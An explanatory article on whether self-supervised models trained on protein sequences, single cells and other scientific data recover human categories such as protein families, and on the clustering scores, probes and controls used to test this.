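# Self-supervised models trained on scientific data and the natural categories they recover

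## What the models learn from, what the categories are, and what is disputed

Self-supervised models are neural networks that learn by predicting hidden or altered parts of their input, so the training data doesn't need labels. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained such models on protein sequences, DNA, gene activity in single cells, telescope images and recordings of animals. Structure inside the trained models often matches categories that scientists already used, such as protein families, cell types, galaxy shapes and species. Researchers disagree about why. The categories may exist in the world for any good learner to find, or people may have chosen data and tests that made a match likely.

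A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so biologists write it as a string over a 20-letter alphabet. Meta trained its model ESM-2 only to fill in missing letters in tens of millions of these strings. *ProtSent* (Ofer, Perets and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of ESM-2 on 2,207 protein domains (parts of proteins that fold as units) from SCOPe, a database that sorts these domains into 917 families. For each of the 1,693 domains with a relative in the set, the test checked whether the nearest other domain, by the numbers ESM-2 assigns, came from the same family. It did for 50% of them with the smaller version and 55% with the larger. ESM-2 had never been given the family names, and a random pick would rarely come from the right family.

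The result is real but modest. HMMER, a standard program that finds related proteins by aligning their sequences, ranked a family member first for 75% of the same domains. ESM-C, a later model with twice as many parameters as the larger ESM-2 version, did so for only 37%.

### Learning without labels

In supervised learning, people supply the answer for every training example, such as labelling a galaxy as a spiral or a cell as a neuron. In self-supervised learning, the answers come from the data itself. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), a paper on AI and brain science, defines the method as withholding or corrupting part of an input and having the model predict that part from the rest. Because nobody has to label the examples, training sets can be enormous. The largest one used for the protein models in *ProtTrans* (Elnaggar, Heinzinger and colleagues, 2020) contained 2.1 billion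 proteins and 393 billion amino acids. Most models in this field are trained on one of three tasks.

One is masked prediction. Suppose a protein begins M-K-T-A-Y-I and the computer hides the A. The model outputs a probability for each of the 20 amino acids at the gap, and training adjusts its parameters so that the probability of A goes up. Over many sequences, training minimises

$$-\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})$$

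where $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_i$ the true amino acid at position $i$. Elnaggar and colleagues hid 15% of the amino acids in most of their masked models. Image models do the same with small square patches of a picture. There is a plain reason to expect some family structure from this task: related proteins tend to have similar letters at corresponding positions, so whatever in the visible part indicates the kind of protein also helps to fill the gap.

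Next-token prediction gives the model only what came before. A token is one unit of input, in this example a single amino acid. After M-K-T the model predicts A, after M-K-T-A it predicts Y, and so on to the end of the chain. The probability of a whole sequence is then the product of the separate predictions,

$$p(w) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

*ProtGPT2 is a deep unsupervised language model for protein design* describes a model trained to predict one token after another, where each token is a short run of amino acids. This lets it generate new proteins as well.

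Contrastive training fills no gap. The model receives an item, a partner that belongs with it and a crowd of others that do not, and training makes its outputs for the matching pair more alike than its outputs for the mismatched ones. CPCProt, one of the protein models that *Functional profiling of the sequence stockpile* compares, learned to pick out the fragment that follows a given piece of protein from among random fragments. With galaxies, the matching pair might be two copies of one photograph, the second rotated and blurred. A common form of the loss is

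$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(a,p)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(a,p_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $a$ is the model's output for the starting item and $p$ is its output for the true partner. The sum runs over all the candidates, including the true partner. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity, and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply training concentrates on the hardest mismatches. A person has to write the rule for what counts as a pair. Ofer and colleagues trained ESM-2 further on pairs of proteins from the same family, after which it found relatives far more often. But that rule uses the family labels, so the improved models no longer count as self-supervised.

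### From a model to a point in space

Each layer of a trained network turns an input into a list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron. Researchers call this list an embedding and treat it as the coordinates of a point. In a language model, for example, the point for "dog" lies fairly near those for "pet" and "furry" and farther from "molasses" (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026). The spaces have far too many dimensions to picture. Minotto, Claessens and Otto (2025), in *Exploring homology detection via k-means clustering of proteins*, used versions of ESM-2 whose embeddings have from 320 to 2,560 numbers.

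A protein model, however, produces one list of numbers per amino acid, and a family is a category of whole proteins, so researchers usually average the lists. If a chain of three amino acids had the two-number embeddings (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4), the embedding of the chain would be (2, 2). Elnaggar and colleagues chose averaging after trying several ways of combining the lists, and *ProteomeLM* uses it to give each of 162 million proteins a single vector of 1,152 numbers. Models of cells usually treat each gene as a token, so a cell's vector can be either an average over its genes or the output for one extra token that stands for the whole cell. Image models can use either method with patches, and audio models can use either with slices of time.

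Averaging happens after training, if the user chooses to do it. Ofer and colleagues point out that ESM-2's training does not reward it for placing the averages of related proteins close together. Any family structure in those averages is a by-product. The embedding also has no name attached, and *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) notes that turning it into a readable annotation takes a further component trained with labels. Human categories therefore always enter at the scoring stage, even when they were not used in training.

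### Five domains and their categories

Here, a recovery is a match between structure in a model's embeddings and a category people had already defined. The match must beat a stated baseline, which can be a simpler method, an untrained network or a shuffled control. The table lists the domains where researchers have looked for recoveries, with a typical training task for each.

| Domain | Input | Typical training task | Human category |
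|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | Amino-acid sequences | Fill in masked amino acids | Families and structural classes |
| Single cells | Activity levels of thousands of genes per cell | Predict hidden genes or their levels | Cell types |
| Genomes | DNA sequences | Predict the next DNA letter | Groups on the tree of life |
| Galaxies | Telescope images | Match altered copies of one image | Shape classes, such as spiral and elliptical |
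| Animal sounds | Audio recordings | Predict hidden stretches of sound | Species, individuals and call types |

The categories in the last column have very different origins, which affects what a match can prove. People sorted galaxies by eye. They defined many protein families by comparing sequences with a computer program, and many cell types by clustering the same kind of gene-activity data that the models now train on.

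### Two readings

One explanation for why models trained without labels find these categories is that the world contains them. Proteins descend from common ancestors and physics limits how they can fold, so families would exist even if nobody had named them, and a model under enough pressure to predict would find them. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the general idea in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). His hypothesis is that most physical systems have a short summary containing everything relevant to distant parts of the world, that many kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same summaries, and that these summaries are the concepts people already use. His example is a gas in a box, where chaos wipes out every detail except the energy, volume and number of particles. Agreement between separately built models seems to support this hypothesis. In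 *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins and found that many arrange the same structures in similar ways. Phillip Isola, who led related work on vision and language models, told Quanta Magazine that such models align "because they're both shadows of the same world". Edamadaka and colleagues are more cautious about the models they tested. On structures unlike the training data, nearly all of these models collapsed onto similar embeddings that held little information.

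On the other reading, a match was likely because researchers picked the categories, the data and the measures. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) described this worry before the current models existed, as a general weakness of learning without labels. It is hard to know whether the structure an algorithm finds is in the data or comes from the researcher's preconceptions. Sequence databases hold the organisms that people chose to sequence, and a telescope survey records the wavelengths its designers chose. The computer scientist Alexei Efros made a similar objection to Isola's evidence. He noted that the test used captioned pictures from Wikipedia, where picture and caption carry much the same information by design. Someone who takes this view can grant that protein families are useful, and even that the models have learned something about them. They claim only that a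 match has a more ordinary explanation than the discovery of what philosophers call natural kinds. Even the standard examples of natural kinds, species and chemical elements, are contested, as *What are the true clusters?* (2015) recounts. Models may also share a summary just because they are trained on similar data under similar pressures.

### What a recovery must survive

A match alone is consistent with both readings. It begins to favour the first only after several ordinary explanations have been ruled out, including the choice of score. When Ofer and colleagues clustered the SCOPe domains by their embeddings in the smaller ESM-2, agreement with the 917 families was 0.82 on one standard measure and 0.05 on another, where 1 is a perfect match on both. Only the second measure corrects for chance. The choice of category matters as much. In *Optimizing protein tokenization*, the similarity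 of two raw embeddings alone distinguished same-family pairs from others with an F1 score of about 0.82 (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and 1 is perfect). *Functional profiling of the sequence stockpile* reports a test on 309,000 pairs in which similarity tracked shared function no better than chance for any of seven models. This result also depends on the measure, because three of the seven came close to some of the better prediction tools when scored by precision.

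The label must also be independent of the model's input. *Lost in Tokenization* (2025) scores embeddings against two sets of "families" that a clustering program made by grouping proteins that share at least 50% of their sequence in one set and 30% in the other. A sequence model that reproduces these groups agrees with another sequence comparison, which may reveal little about biology. Minotto and colleagues had the same problem. They used a database of orthologous groups, which are sets of proteins in different species that descend from one ancestral gene, but its makers had built the groups by automated sequence comparison and clustering. The three researchers treated the groups as the truth while granting that this is "not necessarily true".

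Categories can also correlate with simpler properties, such as length. Elnaggar and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of protein embeddings from a trained network and from an identical one with random weights. The random network still separated short proteins from long ones, so categories that differ in typical length would show up to some extent without training. The trained network separated structural classes and domains of life more clearly, which suggests that training contributed something, although this was judged by eye.

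Human choices can enter training even without labels. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) describes altering images to make contrastive pairs as a common way to build expert knowledge into a model. Researchers who pair a galaxy with its rotated copy have decided that orientation does not matter, as astronomers did long ago when they defined the shape classes. Human choices also affect masked training on proteins. ESM-2's roughly 65 million sequences came from UniRef50, which groups proteins at 50% sequence identity, so a judgement about which proteins are alike shaped the data before training began. *Criteria-first, semantics-later* (2026) argues that self-supervision does not automatically free image-based science from human categories, and recommends making the criteria explicit so that others can test them.

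Last, researchers should not have picked the match afterwards from many attempts. In *Open World Knowledge Aided Single-Cell Foundation Model with Robust Cross-Modal Cell-Language Pre-training* (2026), the researchers clustered cells at 20 settings, compared each result with the annotated cell types and kept the best score. Minotto and colleagues chose their number of clusters, half the number of proteins, partly because it recovered the most known relatives. They disclose this and found a similar optimum in several data sets, which makes the choice less worrying than if they had chosen a separate number for each. Other choices are harder for readers to spot, such as which layer of the network to use, which inputs to test and which of a model's many possible groupings to report. Elnaggar and colleagues warn that a person may see correct patterns even in the map from their random network.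 Analysts could remove most of this freedom by fixing the category, the layer and the clustering settings before looking at the labels.

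## Measuring whether a model has recovered a category

Researchers mostly use four tests to decide whether a model has recovered a category. They cluster the embeddings and compare the clusters with human labels, check whether neighbouring points share a label, search for a single feature that correlates with the label, or train a simple classifier to predict the label from the embeddings. The more label information a test uses, the less a good score shows about how the model arranged its inputs on its own.

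### Four tests, from fewest labels to most

Clustering needs the fewest labels. An algorithm groups the points by distance alone, and researchers use the labels afterwards to score the groups. They usually still use some label information to choose the number of clusters. Ofer and colleagues, for example, set it to 917, the number of SCOPe families among their protein domains.

Nearest-neighbour tests compare items' labels without fitting a model to them. For each item, the researcher finds the closest other item and checks whether the two labels match. Mean average precision (MAP) extends this to the whole ranking. It is 1 if, for every item, all the items with the same label rank ahead of the rest, and it falls as items with other labels move up. A category can pass the nearest-neighbour test without forming a round cluster. If two families lie side by side as long thin chains of points,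 each point's closest neighbour can belong to the same family, but an algorithm that looks for round groups will cut across both chains.

For the single-feature test, researchers first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each embedding $x$ as a sum of a few directions out of many:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ for input $x$ (zero for most features), and $b$ is a constant. Training needs no labels, but the researcher uses them afterward to find the feature that best matches a concept. *ProtSAE*, a 2025 paper on protein models, tried eight activation thresholds for each concept and kept the one with the highest F1. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, extracted 10,420 features from each layer of a small ESM-2. Searching that many features at eight thresholds would mean comparing about 83,000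 candidates per concept, and some would match by luck. Simon and Zou guarded against this by choosing features on one set of proteins and scoring them on another.

Of these measures, a linear probe relies most heavily on labels. The researcher freezes the model and, for each category, fits one weight per number in the embedding, so that the weighted sum is highest for the correct category. The smaller ESM-2 version that Ofer and colleagues tested gives each protein 480 numbers, so a probe for 917 families would have about 440,000 weights. If the probe classifies new proteins correctly, the embeddings contain information about the categories. But the probe can give large weights to numbers that hardly vary, and little or no weight to the numbers that dominate the distances between embeddings.

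### Scores for clusters

The Rand index (RI) considers every pair of items. Two groupings agree on a pair if both put the items together or both keep them apart, and RI is the share of pairs on which they agree. Unrelated groupings also agree on many pairs, as *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) notes, so researchers usually report the adjusted Rand index:

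$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\mathrm{RI} - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]$ is the average for random groupings, usually with the same group sizes. A perfect match gives 1 and chance gives about 0.

Suppose an algorithm sorts eight items, four from each of two true classes, into two clusters. One cluster has three items from the first class and one from the second, and the other has the reverse. Six of the eight items (75%) are then in the cluster where their class has the majority. The clusters and classes agree on 16 of the 28 pairs of items, with six pairs together in both and ten apart in both. Random clusters of the same sizes would agree with the classes on 14.29 pairs on average, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is (16 − 14.29)/(28 − 14.29), or 0.125. The low score is fair because 34 of the 70 ways to pick four items for the first cluster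 do at least this well.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how far an item's cluster narrows down its true category. If $p_{rs}$ is the share of items in cluster $r$ and category $s$, and $p_r$ and $p_s$ are the shares in each separately, then

$$I = \sum_{r,s} p_{rs} \log \frac{p_{rs}}{p_r\, p_s}, \qquad \mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2I}{H(c) + H(g)}$$

where $H(c) = -\sum_r p_r \log p_r$ is the entropy of the clustering and $H(g)$ is the same quantity for the true categories. Some researchers divide by the larger or smaller entropy instead of the average.

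If eight items form four true pairs and each item is placed in its own cluster, it takes 2 bits to specify an item's pair and 3 bits to specify its cluster. Knowing an item's cluster determines its pair, so $I$ is 2 bits and NMI is 4/5, or 0.8. ARI is 0, because any random grouping into eight single-item clusters would match the true pairs equally well. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, use this extreme case to show that mutual information favours groupings with too many groups.

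The bias is severe for protein families because they are many and small. If two people each sorted 2,207 domains at random into 917 groups of nearly equal size, hardly any two domains would share a group in both sortings, yet NMI would be about $2 - \log 2207 / \log 917$, or 0.87. Adjusted mutual information corrects for this by subtracting the average score of shuffled groupings. Romano, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend it for uneven categories with small groups, and ARI for large groups of equal size. SCOPe fits the first case because its families average 2.4 domains and 514 of them have only one.

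The silhouette score measures how well separated a set of groups is in the embedding space. For item $i$, let $a(i)$ be the average distance to the rest of its group and $b(i)$ the average distance to the nearest other group. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

An item at distance 2 from its own group and 4 from the nearest other group has a silhouette score of 0.5. The average over all items ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the groups overlap.

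### One set of proteins under every test

Ofer and colleagues applied these scores to the smaller ESM-2 and to ProtSent, a version of that model they trained further on related pairs. The neighbour rows exclude domains with no relative in the set.

| Score on SCOPe families | ESM-2 | ProtSent | HMMER (alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 0.054 | 0.507 | – |
| NMI | 0.823 | 0.917 | – |
| Silhouette | −0.143 | 0.053 | – |
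| Nearest neighbour in the right family | 49.9% | 68.5% | 75.3% |
| A relative among the ten nearest | 76.1% | 92.2% | 89.8% |
| MAP | 0.421 | 0.646 | 0.607 |

By ARI and silhouette, ESM-2's original embeddings barely group the families. The NMI adds little evidence of recovery because, although high, it is below what the two random sorters would get. That comparison is only rough, since real families vary in size, which lowers the chance level. The neighbour score looks better because it depends only on the closest point, not on the overall layout.

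NMI and ARI also disagree on cell data. In *Cell-ontology guided transcriptome foundation model*, Yuan, Zhan and colleagues (2024) clustered embeddings from scGPT, a model trained on gene activity. Compared with annotated cell types, the clusters had an NMI of 0.615 but an ARI of 0.258. The paper averages these two scores with a silhouette score to get 0.438, which hides the disagreement.

ProtSent's further training used no SCOPe labels. Its training pairs came from another family database, clusters of similar predicted structures, and interacting proteins. The training data included close relatives of most SCOPe domains, but a larger version of ProtSent gained as much on the 164 domains least similar to that data as on the most similar ones, so memorised sequences are unlikely to explain the gain.

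Ofer and colleagues fitted linear probes for 17 other properties, such as where in the cell a protein works and whether it binds metal. The probes did worse on ProtSent's embeddings than on the originals for ten properties, about the same for six and better for one. However, a probe that assigned proteins to folds, which are broad groupings by shape, did no worse, with an accuracy of 0.690 on the original embeddings and 0.701 on ProtSent's. Training the model to place related proteins closer together seems to have removed some information about other properties.

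Even after this training, ProtSent put a relative first less often than HMMER did, though it did better further down the ranking. MMseqs2, a faster alignment program, put a relative first for 38.5% of the domains at its default setting and 65.6% at a more sensitive one, so whether ESM-2 beats it depends on that one setting. Ofer and colleagues also tested proteins chosen because they had no relative that was easy to align. ESM-2 placed 40.7% of them in the right superfamily (a group of related families), compared with 38.0% for HMMER and 34.7% for MMseqs2. The margin of error is about 8 points, so these results don't show a clear advantage for ESM-2.

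### How an embedding can contain families and lack them

A probe can detect a category that clustering misses. For example, an embedding might consist of two numbers, one that runs from 0 to 100 and tracks length, and one that is 0 for one family and 1 for another. Distances between embeddings would depend almost entirely on length, so clusters would not match the families, but a probe could predict the family perfectly from the second number. ESM-2's embeddings have a milder form of this problem. Ofer and colleagues report that, by one measure, the variation in these 480-dimensional embeddings amounts to about 8 effective dimensions.

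Whitening rescales the embedding directions so that they all vary equally. On the fold task, it raised the accuracy of a three-nearest-neighbour classifier on ESM-2 embeddings from 0.584 to 0.680, close to the probe's 0.690. Most of the probe's advantage therefore came from reweighting that requires no labels.

Averaging a protein's amino acid embeddings also discards information. Ofer and colleagues instead compared proteins amino acid by amino acid, matching each one's embedding with the most similar embedding in the other protein. Without retraining, MAP for SCOPe families rose from 0.421 to 0.545 for the smaller ESM-2 and from 0.424 to 0.606 for the larger, level with HMMER's 0.607. ESM-2 therefore provides good support for the claim that predicting sequences requires family information. The stronger claim that the model sorts proteins into families depends on the clustering result, where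 ESM-2 is weakest.

### Controls

An untrained network of the same design shows how much of a score comes from the inputs and the architecture alone. In *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation*, Hallee, Rafailidis and colleagues (2025) compared protein models with random vectors and with a copy of ESM-2 whose weights were randomised. The randomised copy is much harder to beat because it applies the same random operations to every sequence, so similar sequences get similar embeddings. They therefore treat its score as the part of a trained model's score that sequence similarity alone can explain.

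On brain data, an untrained network can score as well as a trained one. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), an untrained network scored 0.956 at identifying which site a brain scan came from, and the same network trained on brain scans scored 0.948. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared six models of the brain's electrical activity with untrained versions of the same networks. For three of the six, the untrained version identified sleep stages at least as well. Scores for two randomly initialized copies of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115, so researchers should test several untrained copies.

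Shuffling the labels gives another kind of baseline, because it breaks any real link between labels and embeddings while keeping the group sizes. A stricter version shuffles labels only among items that match on a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that separate successful from failed internal states of a language model. Success was more common early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The researchers shuffled labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes still beat this control. An equivalent test for proteins would shuffle family labels among proteins of similar length.

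A powerful probe may also learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its score on the real task was much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but always has the same tag in the control, so the control rewards memorisation and hardly resembles language.

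Sparse autoencoders need controls too, because a search through thousands of features will nearly always turn up some match. Simon and Zou counted features with an F1 above 0.5 for at least one of 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of protein annotations. They found up to 2,548 such features in a layer, against at most 46 of ESM-2's own neurons. When they shuffled the model's weights, hundreds of features still matched single amino acids but none matched a biological concept, which is strong evidence that training produced the biological features. However, the exact count depends on their generous scoring rule, which counts a domain as found if a feature responds anywhere in it. One feature responds to only two positions in a domain hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall is 1.0 under this rule but 0.011 if every amino acid counts.

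Studies of language models are more discouraging. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and still got an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 with full training. Simon and Zou randomised only the protein model, so their control does not rule out that a partly random autoencoder would score about as well. *RumiFold* (2026) comes closer to ruling this out because it includes an untrained autoencoder. In a protein model trained partly on functional labels, 13.7% of the trained autoencoder's features matched an annotation, against 1.1% for the untrained one. Most of the matching features detect a family or domain. The raw embeddings of ESM-C, which was trained without such labels, yielded even more matches, although a version of ESM-C had the worst neighbour score of the models that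 Ofer and colleagues tested. This is another case in which a model encodes families but does not arrange its embeddings by them.

### Why two-dimensional maps are weak evidence

Many papers present a recovery as a map with points coloured by category. The usual programs, t-SNE and UMAP, reduce hundreds of dimensions to two while keeping neighbours together where possible. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that the same perfectly clustered t-SNE map can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters, because adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. Suppose squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them. Adding 100 gives 101 and 104, which cuts the silhouette score from 0.5 to about 0.015, but t-SNE still draws the same two clusters. They also proved that almost identical data sets can produce very different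 maps.

Biologists disagree about how useful two-dimensional maps of cells are. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after the reduction to two dimensions. The average overlap (neighbours on both lists divided by neighbours on either) was below 0.3. At an overlap of 0.3, the two lists share about 14 of their 30 cells. Chari and Pachter consider the maps counterproductive even for exploring data.

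Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that the new neighbours are usually of the right type. On their t-SNE and UMAP maps, neighbours shared a cell type more than 90% of the time, against less than 62% on a map that forced the cells into the shape of an elephant. The original papers had defined those types by clustering, so Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and found the same.

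Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the original data. They take this as a sign that distances across thousands of genes are a poor guide to cell types. But the mapping program produces that extra separation, so it isn't evidence of how a model arranged its embeddings. Lause and colleagues recommend using the maps only to form hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the original space.

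## Proteins: families defined by sequence and by structure

The Pfam database groups proteins by sequence, the only input a protein language model receives, while the SCOP and CATH databases start from three-dimensional structures. These groups differ in label provenance, meaning how people drew a category and from what data. A model's match with a structural group is harder to dismiss than a match with a Pfam family, although shared ancestry makes the two kinds of label more closely related than the databases' methods suggest.

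### What a model gains by learning families

Members of a protein family descend from a common ancestor, and evolution has left two kinds of pattern in their sequences. Some positions hardly change, because almost any substitution there stops the protein from working. Other positions change together, which biologists call coevolution. For example, if a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one in the folded chain, a mutation that flips one charge tends to survive only alongside a mutation that flips the other.

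In an invented protein family, positions 12 and 47 touch. Half of the members have lysine (K, positive) at position 12 and glutamate (E, negative) at position 47, and in most of the rest the two are swapped. During training, the computer hides the E at position 47 of one member. A model that used only the overall frequency of each amino acid in proteins would give E a probability of about 0.07, for a loss ($-\log p$) of 2.66.

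The visible positions allow a much better guess. Most protein language models are transformers, networks in which each layer recomputes the numbers for every position as a mix of information from the others, using a weighting called attention. Conserved letters elsewhere in the chain narrow down the family, and in this family position 47 is E about half the time, so the loss falls to 0.69. The visible letter at position 12 is K, and if 95% of the family members with K there have E at position 47, the loss can fall to 0.05. Over millions of proteins, this training rewards a model both for recognising families and for storing which positions vary together.

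Biologists were using coevolution to find contacts before protein language models existed. In direct coupling analysis, they align the members of one family and fit a model of the form

$$P(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}(x_i, x_j)\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the preference of position $i$ for each amino acid, and $J_{ij}$ measures how compatible two amino acids are at positions $i$ and $j$. Strongly coupled positions usually touch in the folded protein. Such a model covers a single family, whereas a language model trains on all families at once and has to infer which family a sequence belongs to.

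### From ESM-1b to ESM-C

In *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning* (2021), Rives, Meier and colleagues trained transformers on up to 250 million protein sequences containing 86 billion amino acids. The best known of these models, ESM-1b, has 33 layers. They trained it to predict 15% of the amino acids, after masking most of these, replacing a tenth with random amino acids and leaving another tenth unchanged. Because of the random replacements, copying the visible amino acids would not always give the right answer.

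To test whether the embeddings reflected distant kinship, Rives and colleagues took proteins from SCOPe, filtered so that no two were more than 40% similar in sequence. They averaged each protein's embeddings and ranked all the other proteins by similarity. They excluded matches from the same family when scoring superfamilies, and matches from the same superfamily when scoring folds, which left 92,944 pairs in 366 superfamilies and 256,806 pairs in 217 folds. HHblits was a demanding baseline because it compares statistical profiles of whole families instead of single sequences. They conclude that the embeddings have structure at several scales, from the chemistry of single amino acids to remote homology, which is common ancestry so old that the sequences no longer look much alike.

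They also trained linear probes to predict secondary structure, the local shapes such as helices and strands that a chain forms. The hardest test used folds absent from the probe's training set. *Deep Learning for Genomics*, a review, reports that probes on ESM-1b distinguished eight kinds of local shape with over 70% accuracy, whether the test proteins came from new families, superfamilies or folds. The probe cannot have memorised shapes fold by fold, but the hold-out applied only to its labels, and ESM-1b itself had almost certainly trained on sequences related to the test proteins.

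Other researchers looked in the attention weights for contacts, which are pairs of amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, reports that up to 63% of a model's high-confidence attention links connected such pairs, against 1.3% expected by chance. The review warns that such a correlation does not prove that the model relies on structure to make its predictions.

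ProtTrans tested how much could be predicted from embeddings alone. Elnaggar and colleagues trained six network designs borrowed from language processing, then fitted supervised predictors to the embeddings. These predictors chose the correct local shape, out of three, for 81–87% of amino acids. They also chose the correct cell compartment, out of ten, for 81% of proteins and separated membrane proteins from soluble ones with 91% accuracy. Earlier predictors of local shape had to search a database for each protein's relatives. ProtT5, the best ProtTrans model, was the first to outperform them without that search, probably because its parameters already held much of the information that a family alignment supplies.

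Later models have improved mainly on structure. Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, trained ESM-C, the successor to ESM-2, on about 2.8 billion sequences. *ESM Cambrian* measures how many of a model's $L$ most confident predicted contacts are real in a protein of $L$ amino acids. On this score, the ESM-C with 300 million parameters does about as well as an ESM-2 with 650 million, and the one with 6 billion clearly beats every ESM-2. But better contact prediction has not brought better grouping, as ESM-C's poor nearest-neighbour score showed, so researchers can't infer from progress on structure that a model has recovered families.

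### Where the labels come from

For each Pfam family, curators align a small set of known members, and the HMMER program turns the alignment into a profile of which amino acids occur at each position. Sequences that score above a cut-off join the family. Masked training rewards a model for learning very similar preferences at each position. A match with Pfam is therefore a good check that training worked, but weak evidence that these groups exist independently of sequence comparison.

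In SCOP, by contrast, experts sorted protein domains by structure into a hierarchy of classes, folds, superfamilies and families. CATH is a similar hierarchy that relies more on automation. *Novel machine learning approaches revolutionize protein knowledge* reports an estimate that nature uses only some thousands of folds, and compares a fold to one of Plato's ideas, more a concept than a real object. Both sides of the dispute about natural categories can use this comparison, because physics may well allow only a limited number of stable arrangements, but someone still has to decide when two slightly different shapes count as one fold.

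The lower levels of SCOP are not purely structural either. *Language Models for Remote Homology* (2023) gives the definitions used in SCOP2, a later version of the database. A family is a group of closely related proteins with clear evidence of their evolutionary origin, and a superfamily contains more distant relatives, which often share only structural features and the layout of their active sites. Because evidence of evolutionary origin includes sequence similarity, a SCOP family is much closer to a Pfam family than the name "structural classification" implies.

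In *Learning Protein Sequence Embeddings Using Information from Structure*, Bepler and Berger (2019) tested several standard programs on SCOPe. Their results show how much of each level sequence comparison can recover. The scores below are average precision over pairs of proteins.

| Program | What it compares | Superfamily | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needleman–Wunsch | Two sequences | 0.584 | 0.409 |
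| HHalign | Two family profiles | 0.864 | 0.621 |
| TMalign | Two three-dimensional structures | 0.833 | 0.851 |

HHalign uses no structures, yet it matched superfamilies slightly better than TMalign, which compares shapes directly. Most of the information in a superfamily label is evidently available from sequence statistics. TMalign was far better at matching folds. Because ordinary sequence comparison recovers folds poorly, a sequence model that recovers them has achieved more than one that recovers only families or superfamilies. This result is most informative when the test excludes pairs from the same superfamily, as the fold test by Rives and colleagues did.

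Bepler and Berger also built a model that beat all of these programs, but they trained it on SCOP labels, so its success does not show that self-supervised training recovers SCOP's categories.

Shared ancestry remains a possible explanation even at the fold level. Two proteins may have the same fold because physics favors the same arrangement for unrelated chains, or because they descend from an ancestor too remote for the curators to establish. If they share an ancestor, their sequences may retain faint traces of it that no curator noticed but that a model trained on billions of sequences could detect. A high score for folds doesn't show which explanation is right. The category would be real in some sense either way, but a learner on a planet where life had a different history would find the same folds only if the physical explanation were right.

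### Matching single features to known biology

Simon and Zou's shuffled control, described in the previous section, showed that the biological features a sparse autoencoder finds in ESM-2 depend on training. But they also report that fewer than 20% of features across the layers matched a Swiss-Prot concept, and that no layer had matching features for more than 143 of the 433 concepts.

At least some of the features that match no annotation track biology that the annotations leave out, though others may be artefacts of the autoencoder. One feature responds to a hexapeptide beta helix, a bacterial-type spiral of strands for which Swiss-Prot has no annotation. Another feature matched the annotation for a short motif called the Nudix box, but also responded strongly to one protein without that label. A different database, InterPro, lists the motif for this protein, so the feature had found a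 case that was missing from Swiss-Prot. However, InterPro relies heavily on sequence profiles, including Pfam's, so this confirmation also came from comparing sequences.

Because annotations covered so few features, Simon and Zou asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model, to describe 1,200 of them. For each feature, they gave Claude example proteins with their Swiss-Prot records and the strength of the feature's response to each. Claude then used its description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72. But Claude also had the new proteins' Swiss-Prot records, so a description could predict well only if existing records reflected the feature's pattern. A feature that follows an undocumented property would tend to score badly or be given the name of the nearest known property.

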